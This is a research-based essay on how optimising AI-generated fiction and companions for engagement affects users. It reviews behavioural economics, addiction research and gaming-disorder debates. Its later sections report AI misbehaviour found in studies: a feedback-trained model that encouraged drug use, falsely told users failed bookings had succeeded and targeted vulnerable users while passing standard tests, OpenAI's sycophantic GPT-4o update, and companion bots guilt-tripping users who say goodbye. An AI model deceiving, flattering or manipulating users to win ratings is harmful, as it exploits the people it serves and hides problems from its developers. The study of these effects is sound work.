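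Later studies give weaker support. In *Sexual Disinhibition under Sexual Arousal*, the study closest to generated erotica, Imhoff and Schmidt played recordings of erotic or neutral stories to 84 students in one experiment and 86 in another. In both men and women, the erotic stories led to less inhibited answers about sex but not about other things. But they had left out 16 people from the first experiment and 19 from the second because their reported arousal didn't fit their group. With everyone included, the second experiment's result was no longer statistically significant.

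Crosby, Buss and colleagues (2021), in *Sex, sexual arousal, and sexual decision making*, showed 140 men and women either an erotic film or nature scenes, and found no significant difference between the two groups in what they said they were willing to do. Average arousal during the erotic film was only about halfway up the scale, so the film may have been too mild, or the sample may have been too small. *Love on the Brain*, a thesis based on 91 men and women, reports a smaller effect in the same direction as the 2006 study. Arousal probably shifts people's answers, but the large shifts in the 2006 study are not a reliable estimate of how much.

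Sexual arousal may also make people less patient. Kim and Zauberman (2013) found that sexual cues made future delays feel longer and made people more impatient to receive money. If that applies to entertainment, a user of erotica would give less weight to being tired the next day than a reader of ghost stories would.

The calm judgement can still be wrong. A person who underestimates their own arousal will also underestimate how much they will enjoy something, and may rule out stories they would later be glad of. The most worrying shifts were in answers about real partners, and asking a model for a scene is different from being willing to act it out.

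### Judging one option or two

Preferences can reverse even when neither time nor mood has changed. Okada (2005), in *Justification Effects on Consumer Choice of Hedonic and Utilitarian Goods*, compared how people judge an option by itself with how they judge it next to another.

Okada began with sales records from a restaurant on three consecutive Tuesdays. On the night when the only dessert was a rich Bailey's cheesecake, 26 of 86 customers ordered it. When the only dessert was a low-fat cheesecake, 23 of 83 ordered it. When both were on the menu, 30 of about 87 customers chose the low-fat one, which sold out, and 18 chose the Bailey's. Three nights at one restaurant can't establish much, so she followed them with an experiment.

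Eighty students considered two $50 vouchers, one for a restaurant dinner and one for groceries, in sessions three weeks apart. When they rated each voucher separately, dinner averaged 12.7 out of 18 and groceries 11.2. When they had to choose between the two, 45 took the groceries and 35 took the dinner. Okada then asked which voucher they would hope for if a friend were choosing for them, and 47 said dinner.

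Okada argues that people want to have fun but feel they need a reason for it. A dinner voucher seems to need no justification when considered alone, but next to a grocery voucher it looks like an indulgence. If a friend makes the choice, the student can have the dinner without justifying it. The majority for groceries was small enough to be due to chance. Comparing each student's ratings with their choice gives stronger evidence, because 19 students rated dinner higher and then chose groceries, while only three did the opposite.

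Okada studied desserts and vouchers, so applying the findings to language model training is an inference. Meta's annotators ranked replies side by side, whereas a user who taps the thumbs up judges one reply alone. The two methods may not measure the same preference. The Bradley-Terry formula gives each option a single score, so it can't represent a preference that depends on how someone asks the question.

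Two reward models fitted to answers from the same 80 students in Okada's study could favor different vouchers. One fitted to the students' own choices would score groceries about 0.25 points above dinner, while one fitted to what they hoped a friend would choose would score dinner about 0.35 points above groceries. If a generator started out offering each voucher half the time and was trained with the same penalty as in the earlier cliffhanger example, it would end up offering groceries 73% of the time with the first reward model and dinner 80% of the time with the second.

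It is less clear which way paired comparisons would push a story. Annotators aren't choosing their own entertainment, so they have little guilt to avoid, though they may prefer a reply that is easy to defend to a supervisor. Cliffhangers and calm endings are also both fun, so the contrast between them is weaker than the one between dinner and groceries. A developer could test this by asking the same readers to rate endings one at a time and, some weeks later, to choose between them.

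If the answers differ, the side-by-side choice isn't necessarily the more reflective one. Someone who picks groceries out of guilt may later wish they had gone out to dinner.

### How general is present bias?

In the early 2000s behavioural economists treated present bias as an established fact. *Quasi-Hyperbolic Present Bias* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2021) describes how that view changed after several careful experiments found no present bias. Like most earlier experiments, these offered people a choice between money now and more money later. People in the earlier studies may have taken the money now because they didn't trust the experimenter to pay later, or because collecting it later was more trouble.

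Money is also an odd reward to test with. The formula concerns when people enjoy a reward, and someone who receives $20 today may not spend it for weeks. Readers enjoy a chapter as they read it, so experiments with food or tedious work are a better guide.

Imai and colleagues pooled 220 estimates from 28 articles on experiments in which people divided money or work between an earlier and a later date. They estimated β, where 1 means no present bias, to be close to 1 for money and between 0.88 and 0.91 for work. They also found signs that researchers were more likely to report results that showed present bias. One correction for this raised the estimate for work to 0.99, statistically indistinguishable from no bias, while other corrections left it between 0.90 and 0.93.

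A broader analysis finds more present bias. Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2025), in *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, drew on 86 studies that used various methods. Their estimate of β is 0.938 for money, after correcting for selective reporting, and 0.750 for other rewards, where they found no sign of selective reporting. The bias was weaker for work than for things people consume. Applied to the worked example, these estimates set the highest cost at which a reader would still take a chapter worth 10 points at midnight:

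| Source of β | β | Highest cost the reader accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 0.6 | 16.7 |
| Rewards other than money, Cheung and colleagues (2025) | 0.750 | 13.3 |
| Work, Imai and colleagues | 0.88 to 0.91 | 11.0 to 11.4 |
| Money, Cheung and colleagues (2025) | 0.938 | 10.7 |

The reader in the worked example is therefore more present-biased than average. With the average β of 0.75, the midnight sum is 10 − 0.75 × 15 = −1.25, and the reader goes to bed. The reader's choice reverses only if β is below 0.667, a threshold just inside the average's 95% confidence interval of 0.643 to 0.857. That interval measures uncertainty about the average, not how much people differ, so many readers could still have a β well below average.

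Estimates vary from study to study. In the 2021 version of the analysis, 57% of the estimates for money showed significant present bias, 36% showed no significant bias, and 7% showed the opposite, a bias toward the future. Adults in the general population were more present-biased than university students, so experiments on students may understate present bias among users of a mass-market app.

A person's present bias can also differ between kinds of reward. Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2020), in *Present bias for monetary and dietary rewards*, tested 697 low-income Chinese high school students and found strong present bias for both money and food, but the two were only moderately correlated within individuals. Although these were teenagers, the result is a reason not to assume that someone who is impulsive about food or money will be impulsive about stories. The non-monetary rewards in the 2021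 analysis were things like food, work and health, so applying a β of 0.75 to fiction is an extrapolation.

The bias may also fade quickly. Imai and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Ned Augenblick that found a delay of a few hours reduced it substantially. If the same is true of fiction, a developer could learn a lot by asking readers at 10 p.m. how late they want to stay up.

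## Wanting without liking, and the dispute over gaming addiction

Present bias makes people give too much weight to a pleasure they do get. In the worked example, the extra chapter was worth 10 points and the reader enjoyed all 10. But people also pursue things they barely enjoy. One theory of addiction explains this by separating liking, the pleasure an activity gives, from wanting, the drive to seek or continue it. If entertainment can strengthen wanting without increasing liking, engagement could rise for months while enjoyment stays flat.

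### How researchers separated wanting from liking

In the 1980s, most neuroscientists believed that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produced pleasure. Robinson and Berridge did too, until experiments on rats changed their minds, as they recall in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (2024).

A rat's facial expressions give a clue to whether it enjoys a taste. Babies, apes and rats all react to sweet tastes with expressions such as licking their lips, and to bitter ones with expressions such as gaping. Dopamine-blocking drugs did not change rats' expressions when they tasted sugar, although the researchers had expected them to show less pleasure. Other rats, which had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in the relevant brain regions, never ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord, but they reacted normally to a sweet solution placed in their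 mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue and eat more food without showing any more pleasure in it.

Robinson and Berridge concluded that dopamine produces "incentive salience", which makes rewards and the cues that predict them grab attention and attract the animal. They put "wanting" in quotation marks when they mean this attraction, because it can occur without conscious desire.

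Their 1993 theory of addiction builds on this. When susceptible people take a drug repeatedly, with breaks in between, their dopamine system becomes more reactive. This change, called sensitisation, can last for years after they stop. Because the system drives wanting and not liking, cues such as the sight of the drug then trigger stronger urges, even if the person enjoys the drug no more than before, or less. The theory requires only that wanting grows out of proportion to liking.

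In an extreme demonstration, researchers stimulated part of rats' brains whenever the rats encountered a rod that gave mild electric shocks. Rats normally avoid the rod after one or two shocks, but these rats kept returning to touch it and climbed over a barrier to reach it.

The evidence in people is less direct but supports the same conclusion. Patients with Parkinson's disease, which depletes dopamine, give milkshakes normal ratings for pleasantness even when they are apathetic about getting them. In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a dose of cocaine too small to feel and another for salt water. They said both were worthless, yet pressed the cocaine button more. In a ten-year study of drinkers, those who developed alcohol use disorder reported wanting alcohol more over time, while their liking for it remained high and stable.

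The evidence most relevant to entertainment comes from Parkinson's medication. Up to 45% of patients who take drugs that directly stimulate dopamine receptors may develop strong new urges, which can lead to compulsive gambling, shopping, internet use or pursuit of pornography. Without medication, Parkinson's patients are less likely than other people to have these problems.

These patients show that a drug acting on dopamine can push someone into a behavioural addiction, but not that a behaviour can sensitise the brain by itself. Robinson and Berridge devised the theory for drugs, but they now believe that some people become sensitised without taking any. They cite brain scans in which compulsive gamblers, binge eaters and people in treatment for compulsive sex or pornography use react unusually strongly to the relevant cues. But these studies compare people who already have a problem with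 people who don't, so the behaviour might cause the strong reaction rather than result from it. Applying the theory to games and stories extends it beyond the behaviours in these studies.

*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025) argues that wanting normally follows the value of the reward, and that when the two separate, it is often because something has artificially interfered with dopamine, as cocaine does. Robinson and Berridge estimate that even among people who try heroin, only 25–40% become addicted. A reader who is desperate for the next chapter therefore probably wants it because the last one was good, though wanting without liking is a reasonable hypothesis about a minority of readers.

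A developer could test this by asking readers before each session how much they want to read, and afterwards how much they enjoyed it. Researchers have measured both in users of AI companions. If wanting rose over several months and enjoyment didn't, the result would fit the theory, although habit could produce the same pattern.

### Variable rewards

A reward schedule is the rule that determines when an action brings a reward. On a fixed schedule, for example, every fifth chest in a game contains treasure. On a variable schedule, each chest might have a one-in-five chance of containing treasure. The player still opens five chests per treasure on average, but the next chest could always contain treasure, and sometimes twenty in a row are empty.

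Uncertainty seems to strengthen wanting. Robinson and Berridge report that a cue followed by a reward half the time attracts rats more strongly than one followed by a reward every time, although it predicts the reward less reliably. Rats exposed to uncertain food rewards also respond more strongly to amphetamine later, as if they had already had some of the drug. A game's unpredictable rewards might therefore sensitise somebody without drugs, but most of this evidence comes from animals.

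The designer of a conventional game can set the same odds of finding treasure for every player. A generated game creates each room as the player enters it, so the software could also set different odds for each player. It might start everyone at one in five and record how many empty chests each player tolerates before quitting. If one player usually quits after four empty chests, the software could put treasure in the fourth. If another will open fifteen, it could make treasure rarer. An algorithm that tried small changes and kept those that lengthened sessions could arrive at such a schedule without a designer choosing it.

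Besides treasure, a model could ration clues about the voice in the cellar, explicit scenes, or moments when the brother says he is proud of the reader. These cost almost nothing to generate, so any scarcity is the developer's choice.

Some unpredictability arises without planning. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can produce a dull reply and then a wonderful one. In Chai's app, which Irvine and colleagues studied, a button gave users another partly random reply each time they pressed it.

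Uncertainty is also much of the fun, and a treasure hunt with treasure in every chest would be tedious. Before play starts, a developer could tell players the odds and let them choose how often treasure appears. Players who choose rare treasure have endorsed the long search, at least at that point. They haven't endorsed it if the odds depend on how close they are to quitting and the developer never tells them.

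### What counts as a disorder

The World Health Organization (WHO) includes gaming disorder in the eleventh edition of its *International Classification of Diseases* (ICD-11). The January 2026 wording, available in Find-A-Code's *6C51 Gaming disorder*, describes a persistent or recurrent pattern in which a person has impaired control over gaming, gives it increasing priority until it takes precedence over other interests and daily activities, and keeps playing, or plays more, despite negative consequences.

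According to WHO's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the pattern must cause significant impairment in areas such as family life or work, and it would normally have lasted at least 12 months. CISMeF's *Gaming disorder* notes that clinicians may accept a shorter period if the person meets every requirement and the symptoms are severe. The definition sets no limit on hours of play.

*Emerging experience with selected new categories in the ICD-11* (Reed, First and colleagues, 2022) sets out the criteria for compulsive sexual behaviour disorder. For around six months or more, the person persistently fails to control intense, repetitive sexual impulses, which leads to repetitive sexual behaviour. They must also show at least one of four signs: neglecting their health or responsibilities because the behaviour has become so central, making numerous failed attempts to cut back, continuing despite adverse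 consequences, or continuing even though they get little or no satisfaction from it. The pattern must cause marked distress or significant impairment, and must not be better explained by another disorder, such as a manic episode.

The sign about satisfaction is close to wanting without liking, but the diagnosis doesn't require it. Gaming disorder has no equivalent sign, so a player could meet its criteria while enjoying every session.

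These categories cover some kinds of generated entertainment better than others. A text adventure is a digital game, and compulsive use of generated erotica could fall under the sexual category. A person who neglects everything else to talk with a platonic companion chatbot might meet neither definition.

Estimates of how many people have gaming disorder vary widely. *Prevalence and Correlates of (Internet) Gaming Disorder among Young Adults in Singapore* cites a meta-analysis of 53 studies with results from 0.16% to 21.76% and a pooled estimate of 3.05%. Another meta-analysis, of 71 studies, found 3.30%. None of those studies used the ICD-11 criteria. A study that did use them, with 560 participants in China and Britain, found 1.80%. *Estimated prevalence of gaming disorder based on ICD-11 and DSM-5 frameworks* (de Ternay, Simon and colleagues, 2026) also found fewer cases under the ICD-11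 criteria than under those of the DSM-5, the American psychiatric manual, in a representative sample of young Swiss men.

Estimates for sexual behaviour depend just as much on what researchers count. Turner, Briken and colleagues (2022), in *The World Federation of Societies of Biological Psychiatry guidelines*, collect surveys that used very different measures:

| What the survey counted | Men | Women |
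|---|---|---|
| More than seven orgasms a week (Germany) | 12.1% | Not included |
| Agreeing that they were addicted to pornography (United States) | 11% | 3% |
| Clinically relevant distress or impairment related to sex (United States) | 10.3% | 7% |
| ICD-11 compulsive sexual behaviour disorder in the past 12 months (Germany) | 3.2% | 1.8% |

Judging compulsion by the number of orgasms would misclassify a happy couple who often have sex. Calling oneself addicted is also an unreliable sign, partly because moral disapproval can lead people to describe themselves that way. The ICD-11 excludes distress that comes entirely from moral judgement and people with a high sex drive who can control what they do.

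### The objection that these labels turn enjoyment into illness

The Royal College of Psychiatrists' *When the fun stops* reports a fear from 2013 that psychiatrists would "make a mental disorder of everything we like to do a lot". Some members of a WHO working group also thought there was too little evidence to include gaming disorder. The University of Jyväskylä's *Five-step Guide for Media and Journalists Who Write about Gaming Disorder* states that roughly half of experts support using the diagnosis in clinical practice, and describes the matter as one of opinion.

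Reed and colleagues defend the diagnosis while admitting that many studies of problem gaming are poor. Some recruited volunteers who weren't necessarily regular players, and some used unvalidated questionnaires. But patients do seek help, and treatment seems to work. In a randomised trial of cognitive behavioural therapy for gaming disorder, 69% of treated patients went into remission, compared with 24% of those on a waiting list. This shows that the patients had a problem that therapy could relieve, but not whether that problem is a distinct illness or, for example, a form of depression that shows up as gaming.

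The objection is strong against surveys that count hours, frequency or enthusiasm. It is weaker against the ICD-11 definition, which requires loss of control, harm and continued play together. But a clinician still has to judge what counts as harm, and a player who drops an unpromising career to spend more time on games may not see that as harm.

A developer doesn't need to resolve the dispute, because someone can fall well short of a diagnosis and still regret most of their evenings.

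### Play time and wellbeing

If long hours usually harmed people, studies of play time should detect it. Early research relied on players' estimates of their own hours, but games companies have since shared play-time logs with researchers.

*Video game play is positively correlated with well-being* (Johannes, Vuorre and Przybylski, 2021) matched survey answers from players of *Plants vs. Zombies: Battle for Neighborville* and *Animal Crossing: New Horizons* to logs of their play. People who played more felt slightly better. Play may have improved their mood, or cheerful people and people with free time may play more.

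In a larger study, *Time spent playing video games is unlikely to impact well-being*, Vuorre, Johannes and colleagues (2022) combined six weeks of play logs from 38,935 players, supplied by seven publishers, with three rounds of surveys. They found little to no evidence that play time affected wellbeing, and concluded that any average effect is probably very small. Players' motivations did seem to matter for wellbeing.

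Ballou, Vuorre and colleagues (2025) extended the research to 150 Nintendo Switch games in *Perceived value of video games, but not hours played, predicts mental well-being*. The 703 American adults they studied had played for more than 140,000 hours in total, or about 200 hours each on average. Play time over either the past hour or the past year didn't predict life satisfaction, mood, depressive symptoms or general mental wellbeing. The statistical tests were not precise enough to rule out every meaningful effect, but the results suggest that an effect lasting more than two hours after play is unlikely.

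Players' own assessment of the value of their gaming time, which Ballou and colleagues call "gaming life fit", did correlate with wellbeing. This measure is close to reflective endorsement. The direction of causation is unclear, since people who are already content may judge their gaming time more favorably. The participants were also casual players, so the study offers little evidence about people who play for most of the day.

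A near-zero average effect can hide serious harm to a few people. If 3% of players lose a full standard deviation of wellbeing, a large drop, and the rest are unaffected, average wellbeing falls by only 0.03 standard deviations. If the rest each gain 0.03, the average barely changes. In a sample of 703, the harmed group would be about 21 people, and chance alone could easily shift the average by 0.04.

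But we would also see a near-zero average if games harmed nobody. To find out which is true, researchers need to measure how much the effect varies from person to person.

### An experiment on unwanted use

The best evidence on such differences comes from social media. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) defines addiction as habit formation combined with self-control problems, and reports an experiment to measure both.

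In their model, past use builds up a stock of habit, s, which makes further use more appealing. If x is the amount of use in one period, the stock in the next is:

s(next) = ρ × (s + x)

The factor ρ (rho) sets how much of the habit survives from one period to the next. If ρ is 0.5 and someone with no habit uses an app for 10 hours, their habit stock is 5 in the next period. If they then stop, it falls to 2.5 in the following period. A second quantity, γ (gamma), represents temptation. In the moment, each hour of use seems worth γ more than it did in advance, so the person uses the app more than they planned.

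In 2020, Allcott and colleagues recruited about 2,000 American adults through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. An app recorded the time they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. To measure habit, the researchers offered a random quarter of the participants $2.50 for every hour by which they cut their use over three weeks. This group used the apps for 56 minutes a day less than participants without the offer, a 39% reduction. Their use was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that. Without habit formation, it should have returned to normal once the payments ended.

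To measure self-control problems, the researchers gave a random 60% of participants a tool for setting daily limits on each app. Changes took effect the next day, so nobody could raise a limit for the current day, although most could get extra time, often after a short wait. The tool reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Although using it was optional, 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept those limits until the final weeks. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks.

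Participants predicted their future use fairly well. Those with neither the payment nor the tool underestimated it by about 6 minutes a day, or 4%, even though the researchers had just told them their recent use and offered a reward for accuracy. So most were closer to the sophisticated reader described in the previous section than to the naive one.

Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. The limits removed only 22 minutes. The rest comes from projecting how overuse builds habit in the long run, so it depends more heavily on the model's assumptions. The calculation also treats the earlier judgement as the correct one, which is more doubtful for a story the reader hasn't read yet.

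The average again hides large differences between participants. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a later report on the experiment, estimates that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% did not want to change how much they used their phones, while about 40% wanted to cut back by more than a fifth.

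Paying people to cut back raised their overall wellbeing by only 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because they could concentrate better. It had no significant effect on happiness, life satisfaction, depression or anxiety. As Allcott and colleagues point out, people can use a product more than they would like and still get a great deal from it.

The participants were volunteers in the early months of the pandemic, and the surveys guided them through setting limits, which probably increased the tool's effect. Social media also has pressures that a private story lacks, such as the fear of missing what friends are doing. The 31% figure is therefore not an estimate for generated entertainment, but a developer could copy the design.

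### Telling endorsed heavy use from unwanted use

Two people could each spend 25 hours a week on the story of the brother and the cellar, with identical session lengths and return visits. One looks forward to it all day, skips it when friends visit and has no interest in a time limit. The other has deleted the app four times, often skims chapters without much pleasure, and sets a limit as soon as the developer offers one.

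The most reliable warning sign is that people repeatedly fail to stick to their own plans; one late night isn't enough. The ICD-11 criteria for compulsive sexual behaviour include failed attempts to cut back, and people in the experiment used less when they could set limits for themselves in advance. Continuing despite harm they recognise is also strong evidence, particularly if they would give up the same hours for a small payment.

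Continuing without much enjoyment most directly suggests wanting without liking, though this sign is less well tested outside drug use. A single dull session means little, because people keep reading a slow book in the hope that it will improve. A strong craving is not a warning sign by itself, since readers of suspense pay to feel one.

Setting a limit and keeping it is good evidence that someone wants to use the product less. Declining to set one is weaker evidence that they are content with their use, because naive users don't think they need a limit. Developers should therefore also ask users how well the time they spend fits with the rest of their lives, as Ballou and colleagues did.

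The same approach works for individual features. Allcott and colleagues call a feature addictive if people choosing in advance would prefer not to have it, even though they use it in the moment. An engaging feature also increases use, but people are happy to let themselves have more of it. A developer could ask readers on Sunday whether they want cliffhangers at the end of that week's late chapters. If most say no, but the same readers tap for more whenever they get one, the cliffhangers are leading them to read more than they wanted to.

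A short delay may be enough of a remedy. In the experiment, some participants who reached a limit could extend it only after a wait of 2, 5 or 20 minutes, and Allcott and colleagues are now studying how these delays compare. They reason that even a short wait will help if temptation fades quickly. A two-minute wait before the next chapter might be enough to help a reader who would rather be asleep, and would be only a minor inconvenience to one who is enjoying the night.

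## What training on engagement and instant ratings produces

Suppose a developer changes how a model writes its chapters, and the average session grows from six chapters to nine. Readers may be enjoying the story more, or they may be finding it harder to stop. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, present a mathematical model in which either cause can produce the same session length. They assume that the company only wants to make its users happy, but it still goes wrong because it treats what people do as a measure of what they want.

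### One reader with two selves

Kleinberg and colleagues' model divides a user into a reflective self and an impulsive self. They had feeds of posts and videos in mind, but a chapter can be treated like a post.

The reflective self gains v from each chapter while it is interested and nothing from chapters after that. Each chapter also takes time that would have been worth W if spent on something else, such as sleep. After each chapter, the reflective self still wants more with probability q, so its interest lasts 1/(1 − q) chapters on average. If q is 0.8, that is five chapters.

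The impulsive self doesn't plan. Each chapter grabs it with probability p, and when that happens the reader taps for the next one without considering whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. The reader can stop only when the reflective self has had enough and the latest chapter fails to grab the impulsive self. On average, readers continue for p/(1 − p) chapters after they want to stop, and they lose W on each one.

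Adding the wanted and unwanted chapters together gives:

expected length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8. The reader wants five chapters and gains 1 from each, after allowing for the time. If p is 0.5, they also read one unwanted chapter, so the session lasts six chapters and is worth 4. If p rises to 0.8, they read four unwanted chapters, and the session lasts nine chapters and is worth 1. At 0.85, the session would be worth −0.67. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that a user who expects to lose by visiting stays away, so length and value both drop to zero.

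A developer who watched only session length would see it rise steadily until the reader suddenly left. Engagement peaks when p is about 0.833, where sessions last ten chapters and are worth nothing to the reader. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that engagement always peaks where sessions are worth nothing if p is the only thing a developer can change. Real readers differ in how else they could spend the evening, so they would leave gradually, starting with those who have the best alternatives.

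Sessions can also lengthen for other reasons. In these examples, W is always 1:

| Change to the story | p | q | v | Expected chapters | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Harder to put down | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2 | 9 | 1 |
| Stays interesting for longer | 0.5 | 0.875 | 2 | 9 | 7 |
| Padded, with less in each chapter | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 11 | 3 |

The story that is harder to put down and the one that stays interesting both produce nine-chapter sessions, but the first is worth 1 to the reader and the second is worth 7. Padding lengthens sessions the most and lowers their value, without making the story any harder to put down. For example, a reader who wants to know who is in the cellar finds out after ten chapters instead of five.

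The model simplifies by assuming that readers know from experience what a visit is worth. The naive reader described earlier would keep opening the app even when visits weren't worth it. The model also leaves out habit and treats the reflective self's view as correct. It gives every chapter the same average value until interest runs out, although a good ending can make up for a slow middle. But none of these simplifications would help a developer infer value from session length alone.

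### When longer sessions are a good sign

Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that maximising engagement gives users close to the best available result when no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. They compare a company that maximises engagement to a party host who refills whatever the guests finish. Refilling works for salad, but guests who have finished a bowl of crisps may want the host to take the bowl away.

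A story generator can easily violate both conditions, since it can write cliffhangers and pad the story. But a developer shouldn't remove everything that makes readers want to continue, because what appeals to the impulsive self often pleases the reflective one too. Suppose cliffhangers make each chapter more enjoyable, so that v is 2 + p, while W stays at 1 and q at 0.8. Without cliffhangers, a session lasts five chapters and is worth 5. The reader does best when p is about 0.55, where sessions last 6.2 chapters and are worth 6.5. As p rises further, sessions get longer but lose value, until they last 14.5 chapters and are worth nothing.

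A developer needs information besides session length to find out which side of the peak it is on. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest counting how many people use the service at all, since longer sessions among fewer users are a bad sign. They also suggest surveying users after sessions to see whether the longer ones were worth more. Many departures at a break suggest that the story is very moreish.

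A developer who judges changes by session length would tend to remove such pauses. At Chai, Irvine and colleagues found that adding one second of delay to each reply shortened conversations by about 3%, and adding two seconds by about 6%.

### Early experiments with chatbots

Chai's 2023 tests are an early example of a company selecting replies to prolong conversation. Chai trained its reward model on the app's logs. In the version that worked best, a reply counted as a success if the user sent at least two more messages after it. More data helped a lot, and with 24 million examples the reward model lengthened conversations by about 50%.

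In the thirty-day test described earlier, rewarding continued conversation lengthened conversations the most, while rewarding replies that users accepted brought more people back. A third version, which required both, raised retention the most, by 30.3%, and lengthened conversations by 16.8%. If people return only when a visit is worth their time, as Kleinberg and colleagues assume, developers can learn something about value from rejected replies that they can't learn from conversation length. But Irvine and colleagues did not ask users whether they were glad they had talked longer.

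A reward model trained on star ratings lengthened conversations by 9.8% when it predicted whether a reply would get at least three stars out of four. One that predicted whether a reply would get all four stars had no clear effect, so avoiding bad replies seems to have mattered more than seeking out the best.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied the effects of training a model directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played users who talked to it and rated its replies. Williams and colleagues then trained it to produce more of what had earned a thumbs up, and repeated the cycle several times.

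Researchers designed situations in which some users would reward bad behaviour. In one, a user told a therapy chatbot about wanting to take drugs and liked replies that encouraged it. In another, a booking tool failed out of the user's sight. Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging the drug use and telling users that their failed bookings had succeeded. Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

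In the therapy conversations, Williams and colleagues then reduced the share of users who rewarded harmful replies to 2%. The model learned to recognise these users from hints in their background that they were gullible or dependent, and behaved well with almost everyone else. A developer who looked at average behaviour would therefore have missed the problem, and standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference from the original model.

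The attempted fixes had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples made little difference to the therapy chatbot, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations stopped the booking assistant from lying, but the assistant then learned to talk users out of booking. The later discussion of training covers more promising remedies.

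Williams and colleagues chose which simulated users would reward harm, so their experiment shows that a model can learn to identify such users, but not how common they are. They acknowledge that some of the simulated feedback was unrealistic, and none of the situations involved entertainment. Fiction is still a concern because a few heavy users produced most of the fiction in the public chat logs described earlier. If the users who reward harm are among the heavy users, they will supply far more than 2% of the training data.

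### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A few months later, something similar happened in ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people were using. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models, that made it markedly more sycophantic, or prone to telling people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

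OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each of the update's changes had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The ratings are therefore one suspected cause among several, and OpenAI did not publish an experiment separating their effects.

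Before release, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage with those of other users. The users who had the update seemed to like it. The automated tests of behaviour also looked good, though none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. Despite these concerns, OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, which it later called the wrong decision.

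OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), its first statement about the episode, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It reported 500 million weekly users. A longer trial might have helped, since the appeal of a warm model can decline over several weeks, as the next section describes.

Most of the harm OpenAI describes involves people who bring real problems to a chatbot. In a story, too much agreement is more likely to be dull than harmful. If a heroine's brother approves of everything she does, the reader loses the kind of argument that made the last chapter good, even though each agreeable line might earn a thumbs up when it appears.

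### Replies to users who say goodbye

Goodbyes are a good place to look for the effects of engagement targets, because the user has just said they want to stop. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found that between 11.5% and 23.2% of chatbot conversations in each of three sets included a farewell. People who had exchanged more messages were more likely to say goodbye.

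They then tested six companion apps with 200 conversations each. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four rounds of messages with the companion and then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". Two people judged whether the companion's reply was manipulative:

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
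| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five apps was 37.4%. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. In other replies, the companion implied that leaving would hurt it, demanded an answer or hinted at something the user would miss. In about 13% of the manipulative replies, the companion wrote as though it could physically stop the user from going.

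These figures do not show that engagement training caused the behaviour. Companions also learn from romance novels and soap operas, where people often beg each other to stay. On several of these apps, the researchers picked popular characters, who may have been written to be dramatic. Chai had the lowest rate of the five, even though it had published its method for rewarding longer conversations two years earlier. It may have changed its methods since. Flourish, a wellbeing app run by a public benefit corporation, shows at least that a companion can let people leave.

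De Freitas and colleagues also tested whether the tactics work. They paid 1,161 American adults to talk to a chatbot called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Participants received one of six replies at random and could then leave or carry on for up to ten minutes. Those who got a polite farewell sent an average of 0.23 further messages and stayed for 16 seconds. Those who were told that Jessie wanted to say one more thing sent an average of 3.60 and stayed for 98 seconds. The other four tactics produced averages of between 0.93 and 1.59 messages.

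Participants then rated how they had felt just after reading the reply. Curiosity explained why people stayed when Jessie had more to say, and anger accounted for some of the extra messages with every tactic. Expecting to enjoy more conversation did not explain why people stayed. De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply. In about three-quarters of them, the participant repeated that they wanted to leave, and many stayed partly out of politeness. Some people reassured the chatbot that it had been good company. In engagement data, all of these messages would count in favour of the reply.

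The participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes, in a single conversation, so the experiment provides little evidence about guilt towards a companion someone has known for six months. In a further experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that the tactics made people feel more manipulated, more inclined to quit and more likely to criticise the app to others. Needy and coercive replies had the worst effects.

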